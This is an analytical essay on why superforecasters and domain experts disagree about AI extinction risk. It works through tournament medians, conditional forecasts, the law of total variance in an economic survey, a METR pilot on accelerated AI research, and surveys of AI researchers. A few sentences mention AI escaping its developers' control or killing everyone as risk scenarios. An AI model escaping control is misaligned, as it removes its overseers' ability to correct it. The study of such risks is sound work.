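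The result can also depend heavily on the direction of the swap, which the averages don't show. Ignoring the other risk, giving the superforecasters the domain experts' expectations about transformative AI raises their risk estimate from 0.0375% to 0.15%, which closes 27% of the gap between the two products. Giving the domain experts the superforecasters' expectations lowers their estimate from 0.45% to 0.1125%, which closes 82%. The same disagreement about capability accounts for more of the gap in the second case because the domain experts think powerful AI is more dangerous, so each percentage point of probability that it arrives adds more to their estimate.

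Capability's share also depends on the date by which extinction must happen. When that date moves from 2100 to 2200, the superforecasters' forecast of extinction given AGI triples, while the domain experts' rises only from 6% to 7%. Applying the ratio method to the chance that AI reaches the stated level by 2070 and humanity is extinct by 2200 raises capability's share to 34% for AGI and 73% for transformative AI. Some of what the calculations for 2100 count as disagreement about danger is therefore disagreement about how soon after AI's arrival the danger would come. This fits the skeptics' expectation, in the 2023 study, that AI would take centuries to gain decisive power. FRI did not ask for the overall risk by 2200, so the swapping method can't be repeated for that date.

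### The risk outside the named capability

A weakness of the swapping method is that it counts disagreement as being about capability only if it concerns whether AI reaches the stated level by 2070. The risk from AI that reaches the level in 2075 falls under "risk if it does not", along with the risk from AI that never reaches it. Any disagreement between the groups about how likely AI is to reach the level after 2070 is also about capability. Counting all of the last row as capability would raise capability's share of the gap to 54% with AGI and 89% with transformative AI.

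Those are upper limits, and a rough check suggests that the true figure for AGI is much lower. If the yearly chance of AGI stays constant, the superforecasters' 13% chance of AGI between 2022 and 2070 implies a chance of about 8.3% over the following 30 years if AGI hasn't arrived by then. The domain experts' 20% implies about 13%. For late AGI to account for all of the other risk, its chance of causing extinction would have to be 1.3% based on the superforecasters' forecasts (0.109% / 8.3%) and 7.7% based on the domain experts' (1% / 13%). These are close to the 1% and 6% chances of extinction that the two groups gave if AGI arrives by 2070, so late AGI could plausibly explain most of the other risk.

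In that case, the groups would differ by a factor of about 1.6 on the chance of late AGI and by a much larger factor on its danger. Capability would account for about a fifth of the last row, or eight percentage points. Adding these to the original 12% gives about 20%, almost the same as the ratio method's answer for AGI.

The check fails for transformative AI. Under the same assumption, the chance of late arrival is about 2.4% for the superforecasters and 9.7% for the domain experts. The chance of extinction if transformative AI arrives late would then have to be 8% for the superforecasters and 19% for the domain experts, compared with the 1% and 3% they gave for an earlier arrival, even though late AI would have fewer years to do harm. More likely, both groups saw most of the danger in AI that never produces a year of 15% growth, which could include AI used as a weapon or AI that kills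 everybody before the economy has had time to boom. If so, 15% growth is a poor dividing line between safe and dangerous AI, and the shares calculated with AGI are more trustworthy.

### Faults in the inputs

The most damaging fault is the survey's wording. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI, but the survey asked for the probability of human extinction assuming that AGI had arrived. It didn't say that AI had to be the cause, or whether a few thousand survivors would count as extinction. The answers may therefore include the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and anything else that could kill everyone in a world with AGI.

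The Forecasting Research Institute reported tournament medians of 1% and 6% for extinction from any cause, the same as the forecasts given AGI. If those medians replace 0.225% and 2% in the calculation, AGI makes no difference to either group's risk. Swapping the probabilities of AGI then closes none of the gap, so capability's share is zero.

That result is no more reliable than the others. The 6% for any cause comes from domain experts who included specialists in nuclear weapons and biology, while the 6% given AGI comes from people who had worked on AI. Respondents who had just been told to imagine AGI may also have been thinking only of AI when they answered. But the wording casts doubt on Hadshar's conclusion that the superforecasters more than quadrupled their extinction forecasts when they assumed AGI. The rise from 0.225% to 1% supports that conclusion only if both numbers are for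 extinction by AI. If the 1% covers all causes, assuming AGI may hardly have raised the superforecasters' forecasts.

A different problem is that medians do not multiply. These three invented forecasters, who see no risk from weaker AI, show how far wrong the product can be:

| Forecaster | P(C) | P(E given C) | P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 1% | 0.8% |
| Second | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Third | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
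| Median | 10% | 2% | 0.8% |

Each forecaster's own numbers are consistent, but the product of the first two medians is 10% × 2% = 0.2%, a quarter of the median risk. Someone who knew only the medians would infer that three quarters of the risk came from weaker AI, when none of it did. The large "other risk" in the calculations for transformative AI could be partly a result of multiplying medians in this way. The medians for AGI meet the minimum requirement that their product not exceed the overall risk, but this does not show that any individual's forecasts resemble them.

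The samples are also small. When 23 answers are sorted by size, the median is the twelfth. Even if the domain experts had been a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the median would run from the seventh answer to the seventeenth, which covers about half of the respondents. Those two answers may be far apart, since people disagree so widely about AI risk.

There were more superforecasters, but their estimates of danger are so low that small changes greatly affect the result. Their median estimate is a round 1% for both kinds of AI. If it had been 0.5% for transformative AI, capability's share by the ratio method would have been 44% instead of 56%, and at 2% it would have been 77%.

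Finally, the inputs were collected under different conditions. The overall risk comes from the tournament, where participants discussed the questions for months and were rewarded for good forecasts. The other numbers come from the survey, which, as Hadshar notes, had no such discussion or rewards. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, a month after the tournament's forecasts had closed and while the survey was under way. People surprised by ChatGPT could have given a higher probability of AGI in the survey but had no chance to revise their extinction forecast.

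### What individual answers would add

FRI has published the individual forecasts from the tournament. Readers can use them to check whether participants who expected AGI sooner also gave higher risks, but only five domain experts answered the questions about AGI in Bostrom's sense. The forecasts alone do not allow a better calculation, because participants were not asked for the probability of extinction assuming AGI.

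A better calculation would need each person's survey answers matched to their own extinction forecast. One could then multiply each person's own probabilities instead of the group's medians, and exclude people whose numbers contradict one another. One could also use means, because a group's mean risk equals its members' mean risk with AGI plus their mean risk without it, which isn't true of medians.

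Means have a different problem, because a single extreme answer can dominate them. In the tournament's first stage, one superforecaster gave a 21.9% chance of extinction by AI by 2030. Among 88 people, that answer alone adds about 0.25 percentage points to the mean, while the group's final median was 0.0001%. Working with ratios would limit the influence of very high answers, but it fails for answers of zero, which have no logarithm. Seven of the 163 participants who gave a probability of AI extinction by 2100 answered exactly zero. An analyst would have to drop them or replace their zeros with some small number, and the choice of number would affect the result. Even with matched answers, the survey would still not specify the cause of extinction.

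### Conditional forecasts and causes

Even if FRI had asked thousands of people perfectly worded questions, the shares could still mislead. P(E | C) reflects both how much a person thinks C would raise the risk and whatever else they would conclude on learning that C had happened.

An invented superforecaster, Clara, is unsure which of two accounts of AI is right. She gives 90% to the first, on which AI is hard to build and easy to control: AGI has a 5% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it arrives, a 0.1% chance of causing extinction. She gives the remaining 10% to the second, on which AI is easy to build and hard to control, and the two chances are 85% and 1.5%. Her overall probability of AGI by 2070 is

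0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 85% = 4.5% + 8.5% = 13%,

the same as the median superforecaster's.

Now tell Clara that AGI has arrived. This is much more likely on the second account, so her confidence in that account rises from 10% to 8.5 / 13 = 65%. Her probability of extinction given AGI is therefore

0.35 × 0.1% + 0.65 × 1.5% ≈ 1%,

which again matches the median superforecaster. But if she is asked what the risk would be if somebody brought AGI about by 2070 whichever account is true, its arrival tells her nothing about the accounts, and her answer is

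0.90 × 0.1% + 0.10 × 1.5% = 0.24%.

Her conditional forecast is four times her estimate, based on her current beliefs, of how dangerous AGI would be. Most of the difference comes from discovering that she had probably been wrong about AI.

The less likely someone thinks an event is, the more of their other beliefs they may have to revise when told to assume it. The median superforecaster gave transformative AI about one chance in 27, and the median domain expert about one in seven. The superforecasters therefore had to imagine a future further from the one they expected, and perhaps adopt some of the domain experts' other beliefs to do so. The two groups' conditional forecasts could then be closer together than their present views of the danger. Revising these beliefs can also lower someone's estimate of the risk. They might reason that governments would have let AI development continue until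 2070 only if nothing had gone badly wrong, or that a booming economy shows that people have kept control.

Conditional forecasts are still useful for choosing which events to watch. An event can be worth watching whether it would cause a disaster or only reveal that one is more likely than people had thought. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), FRI interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and drew up 75 forecasting questions, using simplified networks of events in which the probability of each event depends on others.

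It does matter for dividing the gap. The swapping method raises the superforecasters' probability of AGI from 13% to 20% and keeps their estimate of danger given AGI at 1%. To reach 20%, Clara would have to raise her confidence in the second account from 10% to about 19%, which would also raise her estimate of danger given AGI to 1.2%. The method would count that increase as a change in her view of danger, although it came from the same change of mind that raised her probability of AGI.

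## Studies that hold AI capability fixed

If people disagree about AI risk mainly because they expect different levels of capability, they should agree once they all assume the same level. The tournament's closing survey asked people to assume AGI, but its wording left the cause of extinction unclear. Two later studies described the assumed AI in more detail, but neither asked about extinction. One asked about growth, work and wealth in the United States, and the other asked about extreme events such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19.

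### Three scenarios for 2030

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy research), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took about eight hours on average. Participants gave forecasts for 2030 and 2050, first all things considered and then assuming that AI would reach one of three levels of capability by the end of 2030.

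In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, does half of the freelance programming jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and unloads the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the programming jobs that would take that person five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, writes books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and negotiates the book contracts. Robots can help in any home or factory.

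Karger and colleagues told participants that the scenarios concerned what AI could do, whether or not anyone used it. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. These instructions separated capability from deployment, which the tournament's growth question had combined.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public 18.1%. The table shows median forecasts for the middle of the century. Growth is the yearly average for 2045–2049, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

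| Group | Growth, everything considered | Growth, rapid scenario | Participation in 2050, rapid scenario | Richest tenth's share of wealth in 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55% | 80% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54% | 80% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% | 75% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% | 80% |

For comparison, growth averaged about 2.4% from 2021 to 2025, participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025, and the richest tenth of households held 71.2% of wealth in 2023.

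The groups' growth forecasts were further apart when they all assumed the same rapid AI progress. Their medians ranged from 2.5% to 3.0% in the overall forecasts, which assumed no particular scenario, and from 3.5% to 5.3% in the rapid scenario. The economists also disagreed more with one another in the rapid scenario. The middle half of their forecasts for growth in 2025–2029 ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, compared with 2.0% to 3.0% overall. People who think rapid progress is unlikely can disagree a lot about its effects and still give similar overall forecasts.

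Every group's median was far below the 15% growth that defined transformative AI in the tournament's survey. The reason economists gave most often was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to raise productivity. They also expected shortages of energy, chips and data centres, and thought an ageing population, trade wars and climate change might offset some of the gains. Many of the tournament's superforecasters had likewise expected AGI without explosive growth.

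### The law of total variance

To measure how much of the disagreement concerns capability, Karger and colleagues used the law of total variance. If Y is an uncertain quantity, such as growth, and S is the scenario that occurs, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

The variance of Y is the average variance within each scenario, plus the variance of the expected values from one scenario to another.

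Suppose an invented forecaster, Dora, thinks rapid and slow progress equally likely. She expects growth of 6% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress, and in each case her standard deviation is one percentage point. The variance within each scenario is therefore 1. Her overall expectation is 4%, and each scenario's expected growth is two points away from it, so the variance between scenarios is

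0.5 × 2² + 0.5 × 2² = 4.

The total is 5. Four fifths of Dora's uncertainty about growth comes from not knowing how fast AI will progress.

When there are several forecasters, each part divides again into each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement among them. The paper illustrates this with two hypothetical forecasters. All other progress, slow or moderate, is treated as a single scenario.

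| Forecaster | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if rapid | Growth otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 8% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% |

A and B give rapid progress an average probability of 25%. Because A thinks it is four times as likely as B does, A's opinion gets 80% of the weight in that scenario, and expected growth there is 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 6% = 7.6%. In the other scenario, A's opinion gets 40% of the weight, and expected growth is 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 2.4% = 2.24%. Expected growth differs by 5.36 percentage points between the two scenarios.

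Disagreement about capability contributes the variance of the two probabilities, multiplied by the square of that distance. Each probability is 0.15 away from the average, so this is

0.15² × 5.36² = 0.65.

Disagreement about effects is the variance between A's and B's growth forecasts within each scenario, weighted by the scenario's probability:

0.25 × (0.8 × 0.2 × 2²) + 0.75 × (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4²) = 0.19.

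Using the paper's standard deviations of 0.9 points for rapid progress and 0.6 otherwise, the total variance is 6.05. Disagreement about capability makes up 11% of it, and disagreement about effects makes up 3%. The remaining 86% is the forecasters' own uncertainty, mostly about which scenario will happen. If we exclude that uncertainty, capability accounts for 77% of the disagreement between A and B.

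### The economists' disagreement

The real economists gave almost the opposite result. These are the shares of the total variance in their forecasts:

| Outcome | Own uncertainty about effects | Disagreement about effects | Own uncertainty about scenario | Disagreement about scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, 2025–2029 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Growth, 2045–2049 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
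| Participation, 2030 | 85.2% | 11.6% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Participation, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Wealth of richest tenth, 2030 | 80.1% | 13.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
| Wealth of richest tenth, 2050 | 79.0% | 19.0% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Disagreement about AI capability never accounts for more than 4% of the variance that comes from disagreement between economists. For growth in 2025–2029, it accounts for about 2% (0.3 / 16.4). Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about whether it will arrive.

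That conclusion fits the answers, but one reason the capability share is so small is that the economists expected rapid progress to make little difference. The published shares imply that, on average, they thought it would raise growth in 2025–2029 by about one percentage point. If they all expect it to add one point, disagreement about whether it will happen hardly affects their growth forecasts. Suppose every economist had forecast growth nine points higher in the rapid scenario, so that rapid progress added ten points, and had changed nothing else. Disagreement about capability would then contribute about a hundred times as much variance and make up roughly two thirds of all disagreement, even though the economists would disagree just as much as before about effects and about how likely rapid progress was.

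The calculation also treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, because participants gave a full range of growth forecasts only for the rapid scenario and for all scenarios combined. This hides the economists' widest disagreement about capability. A quarter of them gave slow progress a probability of 16.8% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The calculation counts any resulting differences in their growth forecasts as disagreement about effects. But this can't explain much, because the median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0% with slow progress and 2.6% with moderate progress. Even if half of the economists had been certain of slow progress and the other half of moderate progress, this would account for only about a quarter of what the calculation counts as disagreement about effects.

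A bigger problem is that neither growth forecast really holds capability fixed during the years it covers. In the scenario, AI reaches a given level by the end of 2030, but the earlier forecast covers 2025–2029, when AI may not have reached that level yet. The later one covers 2045–2049, by which time AI could have improved for another 15 years or more. Two economists who assume the same AI in 2030 may expect very different AI in 2045, and the calculation would count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics.

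Participants may also have imagined different AI capabilities when they read the same scenario, which would make some disagreement about capability look like disagreement about effects. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the problem is small, because participants who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

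### Very capable AI in the slow scenario

FRI had used the same three scenarios in an earlier survey of its expert panel, LEAP, and one critic objected that even the slow scenario describes very capable AI. No scenario fits someone who thinks that household robots will still be unable to unload a dishwasher in 2030, or that AI will handle far fewer than half of day-long programming jobs. The critic also thought that calling such progress "slow" would influence how people judged the technology.

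FRI asked forecasters to choose the scenario that best matched reality overall, so those who expected AI to stagnate could still choose the slow one. This let everyone answer, but it grouped people who expected almost no progress with people who expected a competent digital assistant. The rapid scenario has no upper limit, so it covers both AI that barely qualifies and AI far beyond human ability. Both features make forecasters' capability expectations look more alike than they are. Some experts also thought that AI had already reached the slow scenario when they took the survey in 2025. If people disagree about whether a description fits the present, they probably don't all imagine the same future when they read it.

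### Cunningham's argument

Karger and colleagues present their result as evidence against a 2025 argument by Tom Cunningham, an economist who used to work at OpenAI. Cunningham argued that forecasters of economic growth disagree mainly about how quickly AI will improve, and less about its current economic impact, how fast people will adopt it, or how well its services can replace human ones.

His evidence came from published forecasts, 14 of which Cunningham (2025) lists with their assumptions in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. Their estimates of how much AI will add to growth range from 0.07 to 30 percentage points a year. The lowest is from Daron Acemoglu, who assumed that AI could affect 20% of tasks in the US economy and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh assumed that AI would automate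 every task within 20 years, and their model gave growth of about 18% a year. In a related post, Cunningham (2025) complained that most academic forecasts, including Acemoglu's, effectively assume that AI will not improve. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* also contrasts Acemoglu with Korinek, and begins its explanation of the difference with the question of which jobs AI can automate.

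Cunningham and Karger's team can both be right because they compared different things. Acemoglu and Korinek made such different assumptions about AI that their results hardly conflict. An economist could accept both, using Acemoglu's for AI that stops improving and Korinek's for AI that can do everything. The economists in the survey considered the same three scenarios, and half of them put the probability of rapid progress between 6.7% and 20%. When people's expectations about AI are that similar, most of their remaining disagreement is about its effects. Karger and colleagues accept that their sample and scenarios may have missed the people who expect the fastest progress.

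People who build a model may also not believe its assumptions. Ege Erdil and his colleagues at Epoch AI, a research organisation, built the model with the highest figure on Cunningham's list, but Erdil says he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Differences between models are therefore weaker evidence about why people disagree than a survey that asks the same people about both capability and effects.

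Cunningham has since responded to the survey. In a draft essay, Cunningham (2026), in *Taking AGI Literally*, defines AGI as AI that can do every task any human can do, including physical tasks through a robot, and finds the rapid scenario fairly close to this. He then asks what a standard economic model would predict. He supposes that by about 2030 there will be computing power for 100 million AI workers, each equivalent to a person, and that their number will double every year. Once they greatly outnumber people, the supply of labour roughly doubles every year too. In a common model of production in which workers earn two thirds of national income, output with a fixed amount of capital would then grow by a factor of

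2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59,

or 59% a year. (Cunningham gives a third, which is too low for the assumptions he states.) As people invested the proceeds in more capital, output would come close to doubling every year, until land, energy or minerals ran short.

Cunningham argues that slow adoption would not prevent this. If the economy's potential output doubled every year, potential output would be 32 times its starting level after five years. Even if adoption were so slow that the economy closed only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, 3.5% of the gap after five years would be more than the whole of the original economy. Regulation could hold output down only by becoming much stricter than it is now, and the rewards for getting around it would be enormous.

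Cunningham also considers the defence that the survey's forecasts were moderate because AGI might either raise output or destroy it, which would keep the middle forecast close to normal. In that case, he says, forecasters should have given very wide ranges with lower bottom ends, but they didn't. For 2025–2029, the economists' median estimate of the growth rate with a 90% chance of being exceeded was 1.2% in the rapid scenario, slightly above the 1.0% in their overall forecast.

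The objection about bottlenecks is the hardest to settle. If some essential tasks still need people, those tasks will limit growth however good AI is at everything else. Cunningham replies that AI which leaves such tasks to people is not yet AGI. That is true by his definition, but the survey's rapid scenario requires only that AI surpass people at most tasks. An economist who expects bottlenecks in that scenario is both forecasting its economic effects and doubting that AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. Karger and colleagues would count this as a view about economics, but Cunningham would count it as a view about AI. He says he doesn't know how much of the dispute comes from different definitions of AGI.

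### From growth to extinction

The outcomes in the survey were economic, so its percentages don't directly measure how much of the gap on extinction comes from capability. Disagreement about capability probably matters more for extinction than for growth, because respondents expected powerful AI to make more difference to extinction. The economists expected growth in the rapid scenario to be only about one and a half times as high as in the slow one. Calculations from the tournament's survey implied that domain experts thought extinction about six times as likely with AGI by 2070 as without it.

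The economists' reasons also apply only partly to extinction. Slow adoption would delay the benefits of AI and any harm that depends on people putting it in charge of important systems. It would not prevent a terrorist from using AI to design a pathogen. AI that escaped its developers' control might not have to wait for firms to adopt it either, though the shortages of chips and energy might still limit it.

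Participants who read the same detailed description of AI still disagreed substantially about its consequences so, more generally, different expectations about capability are not the only reason people give different forecasts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, reports that some economists mentioned existential risk, social collapse and war as unlikely events that could affect growth. But nobody asked them for the probability of such events, and a median growth forecast gives little information about them.

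### A pilot on the acceleration of AI research

METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems can do research and programming, worked with FRI on a 2025 pilot study that did cover extreme events. Eight experts with experience in machine learning research or AI forecasting, and ten superforecasters, considered whether AI progress would become at least three times as fast if AI became as good as top human researchers at AI research by 2027. They also considered whether there would be extreme effects on society if progress did speed up that much.

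METR measured progress by "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to build a model with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice as much computing power as an old one, and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has quadrupled. Threefold acceleration meant that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

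The experts initially gave a median probability of 20% for such an acceleration, and the superforecasters gave 8%. METR then asked them to assume that tests had shown AI doing better than human researchers on open-ended research projects that take a month. The experts' median became 20.5% and the superforecasters' became 18%, which shrank the difference by about four fifths, from 12 percentage points to 2.5. We would expect this if the superforecasters mainly doubted that AI could do such research. The experts' median barely moved, perhaps because many of them already expected AI to have this ability.

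Agreement about capability brought the two groups together on only some versions of the question. Assuming that AI would beat people at research tasks that take a day changed little, because many participants in both groups already expected this by 2027. When participants assumed that an expert panel had agreed AI could replace human researchers, the participating experts thought threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

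The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the second step. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year. The experts' median probability for each event was above 18%, more than 36 times the superforecasters' median, which was below 0.5%.

Experts and superforecasters both gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. They raised their estimates by similar proportions, so the ratio between the two groups' estimates hardly changed, but the gap in percentage points grew. For example, if an expert went from 18% to 36% and a superforecaster from 0.5% to 1%, the expert's figure would still be 36 times as high, but the difference would have doubled from 17.5 to 35 points.

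However, their written reasons suggest that they did not all assume the same AI. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived, and they expected AGI to change energy use on a huge scale. The superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI. If METR had told the superforecasters to assume AGI, some might have given higher probabilities. But they also disagreed with the experts about what would happen after AI became powerful. They doubted that AGI would change energy use that much, because they expected physical and technical obstacles to slow it down and people to intervene.

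The study had 18 participants, and some of their answers to the same question differed by several orders of magnitude, so another sample could easily have produced quite different medians. METR calls the results only suggestive and says that its experts do not represent AI experts in general. The events are also a mixed group, since a disaster like COVID-19 would kill far too few people to count as a catastrophe in the tournament, and a doubling of energy use might just reflect a booming economy.

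Even so, the pilot is probably a better guide to disagreement about extinction than the economic survey. In the survey's rapid scenario, superforecasters and AI experts gave fairly similar forecasts of growth by the middle of the century, 4.0% and 5.3%. But those are forecasts of the most typical outcome, and people who roughly agree about that can still disagree enormously about outcomes they consider unlikely. METR asked about unlikely outcomes directly, and one group's estimates were dozens of times higher than the other's, both before and after they assumed faster AI progress.

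## Whether risk forecasts moved when AI advanced faster than expected

Since 2022, AI has reached several milestones sooner than most forecasters expected, which offers another way to test the explanations of the gap. Superforecasters who forecast a low risk because they doubted that powerful AI would come should have raised their forecasts since then, while those who thought such AI would be fairly safe should have changed theirs little.

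How large a rise to expect depends on what level of AI a forecaster considers dangerous. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2100. Becoming certain of it would raise that probability by only a third, and the risk of extinction could rise by no more than that if the forecaster's view of the danger stayed the same. The stricter definition of AGI in the closing survey leaves more room. Take a superforecaster with the median figures from that survey: a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, a 1% risk of extinction with it and a 0.109% risk without it. If recent progress persuaded her that AGI by 2070 was an even bet, her overall risk would become

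0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 0.109% = 0.55%,

about two and a half times the original 0.225%.

### The questions that have resolved

The tournament's superforecasters and domain experts did about equally well overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but both groups expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these average probabilities for the results that AI actually achieved:

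| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The domain experts were less surprised by all four results, but they made larger errors on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median domain expert had expected $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the domain experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The domain experts in each field had expected faster change than the superforecasters, which made them more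 accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did better than the individual forecasters.

Should the results on AI make an outsider trust the domain experts more about extinction? Suppose somebody had been equally inclined to believe either group. The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so after July 2025 this person should put

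8.6 / (8.6 + 2.3) = 79%

of their trust in the experts' view of AI progress. If they shifted their trust on extinction in the same way, their estimate of the risk would rise from 1.7%, halfway between the two groups' medians, to about 2.4%. But that step is justified only if people who forecast AI progress well are also better judges of its danger.

FRI found that the participants who were most accurate on short-range questions were not consistently more or less worried about long-range risk than the others. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This counts against using the resolved questions to decide whose extinction forecasts to trust. However, the accuracy scores covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, so FRI could have missed a link between accuracy on AI and worry about AI.

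The review also compared people's accuracy with the risk forecasts they made in 2022, so it can't show whether those who underestimated AI later changed their minds about the risk.

### Forecasters in 2023

In May 2023, FRI asked a few of the tournament's forecasters whether they wanted to change their forecasts. By then OpenAI had released ChatGPT and the more capable GPT-4. According to a leak, GPT-4 cost $63 million to train, well above the $35 million that the median superforecaster had expected for the most expensive training run by 2024. Astral Codex Ten reports that the forecasters mostly kept their old answers anyway. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration, who were debating AI risk that same spring, also barely changed their forecasts.

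Metaculus forecasters, by contrast, raised their estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15% between the summer of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Their estimate for a catastrophe from any cause rose from 30% to 38%, so AI could account for all of that increase. This is consistent with faster progress making people more worried, but there are other possible explanations. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and people who were already worried may have joined after ChatGPT came out. Public discussion of AI risk also grew a lot that year, and some forecasters may have met the arguments about danger for the first time.

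Alexander calculated that if the tournament's superforecasters raised their estimates by the same factor as Metaculus had, their forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2100 would rise from about 2% to 5%. He doubted they would, since most had already expected AGI by 2100. After reading the tournament's results, he lowered his own estimate of extinction from 33% to between 20% and 25%, despite a year of rapid AI progress.

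### AI researchers from 2022 to 2024

The longest series of forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks them when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asks how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

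*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts collected answers for the next survey in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026. The figures for that survey come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

| Forecast | 2022 | 2023 | December 2024 |
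|---|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Year with a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |
| Extinction or disempowerment, median | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Extinction or disempowerment, mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 18.3% |

Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the median estimate of extinction or disempowerment did not change. In another version of the question, about disasters caused by people's inability to control AI, the median answer was 10% in both years, and the mean fell from 20.5% to 19.4%.

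This is weaker evidence than it looks that capability expectations have little effect on risk forecasts, because neither question had a deadline. Someone who was sure in 2022 that machines would eventually surpass people, and thought this 5% likely to end in disaster, could come to expect it 13 years sooner without changing the 5%. Only people who had doubted it would ever happen, or who thought an early arrival was more dangerous, should have given a higher number. In 2023, AI Impacts added a version limited to the next 100 years, which also had a median of 5%, but there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

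The same surveys asked how soon AI would become vastly better than humans once high-level machine intelligence existed, and those answers were also stable. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that this would happen within two years. The median for within 30 years was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later surveys. Researchers came to expect human-level AI sooner, but they didn't expect much more powerful AI to follow it more quickly.

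Researchers may even have come to see powerful AI as less dangerous on average. AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist. The mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. If researchers thought powerful AI was more likely but less dangerous, the two changes could have offset each other in their overall forecasts.

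In the December 2024 survey, the median estimate of extinction or disempowerment doubled, while the expected date of human-level AI moved by only five years. People tend to answer such questions with round numbers like 5% and 10%, so the median can double when a few people change their answers. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance. In 2024, Portfolio reports, 51% did so across three versions of the question. The mean rose by only about an eighth. The three surveys suggest that researchers became slightly more worried as they came to expect human-level AI sooner, but the size of one change is a poor guide to the size of the other.

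The surveys have other weaknesses. Respondents expected the automation of every occupation more than half a century later than the ability to do every task, though the two are nearly the same. In 2023, AI Impacts respondents asked for the probability of human-level AI by fixed years expected it in 34 years on average, while those asked for the year when the probability would reach 50% expected it in 17. The respondents also changed from wave to wave. In 2023, AI Impacts expanded from two conferences to six publication venues, although Grace and colleagues found no sign that this had much effect. About 15% of those contacted took part that year, and only about 10% did in the latest wave. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less. The series also includes no superforecasters, so it shows how one group's expectations moved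 but doesn't directly measure the gap.

### Superforecasters catch up

LEAP has followed experts and superforecasters since summer 2025. Its experts include AI scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026 in which superforecasters expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts did.

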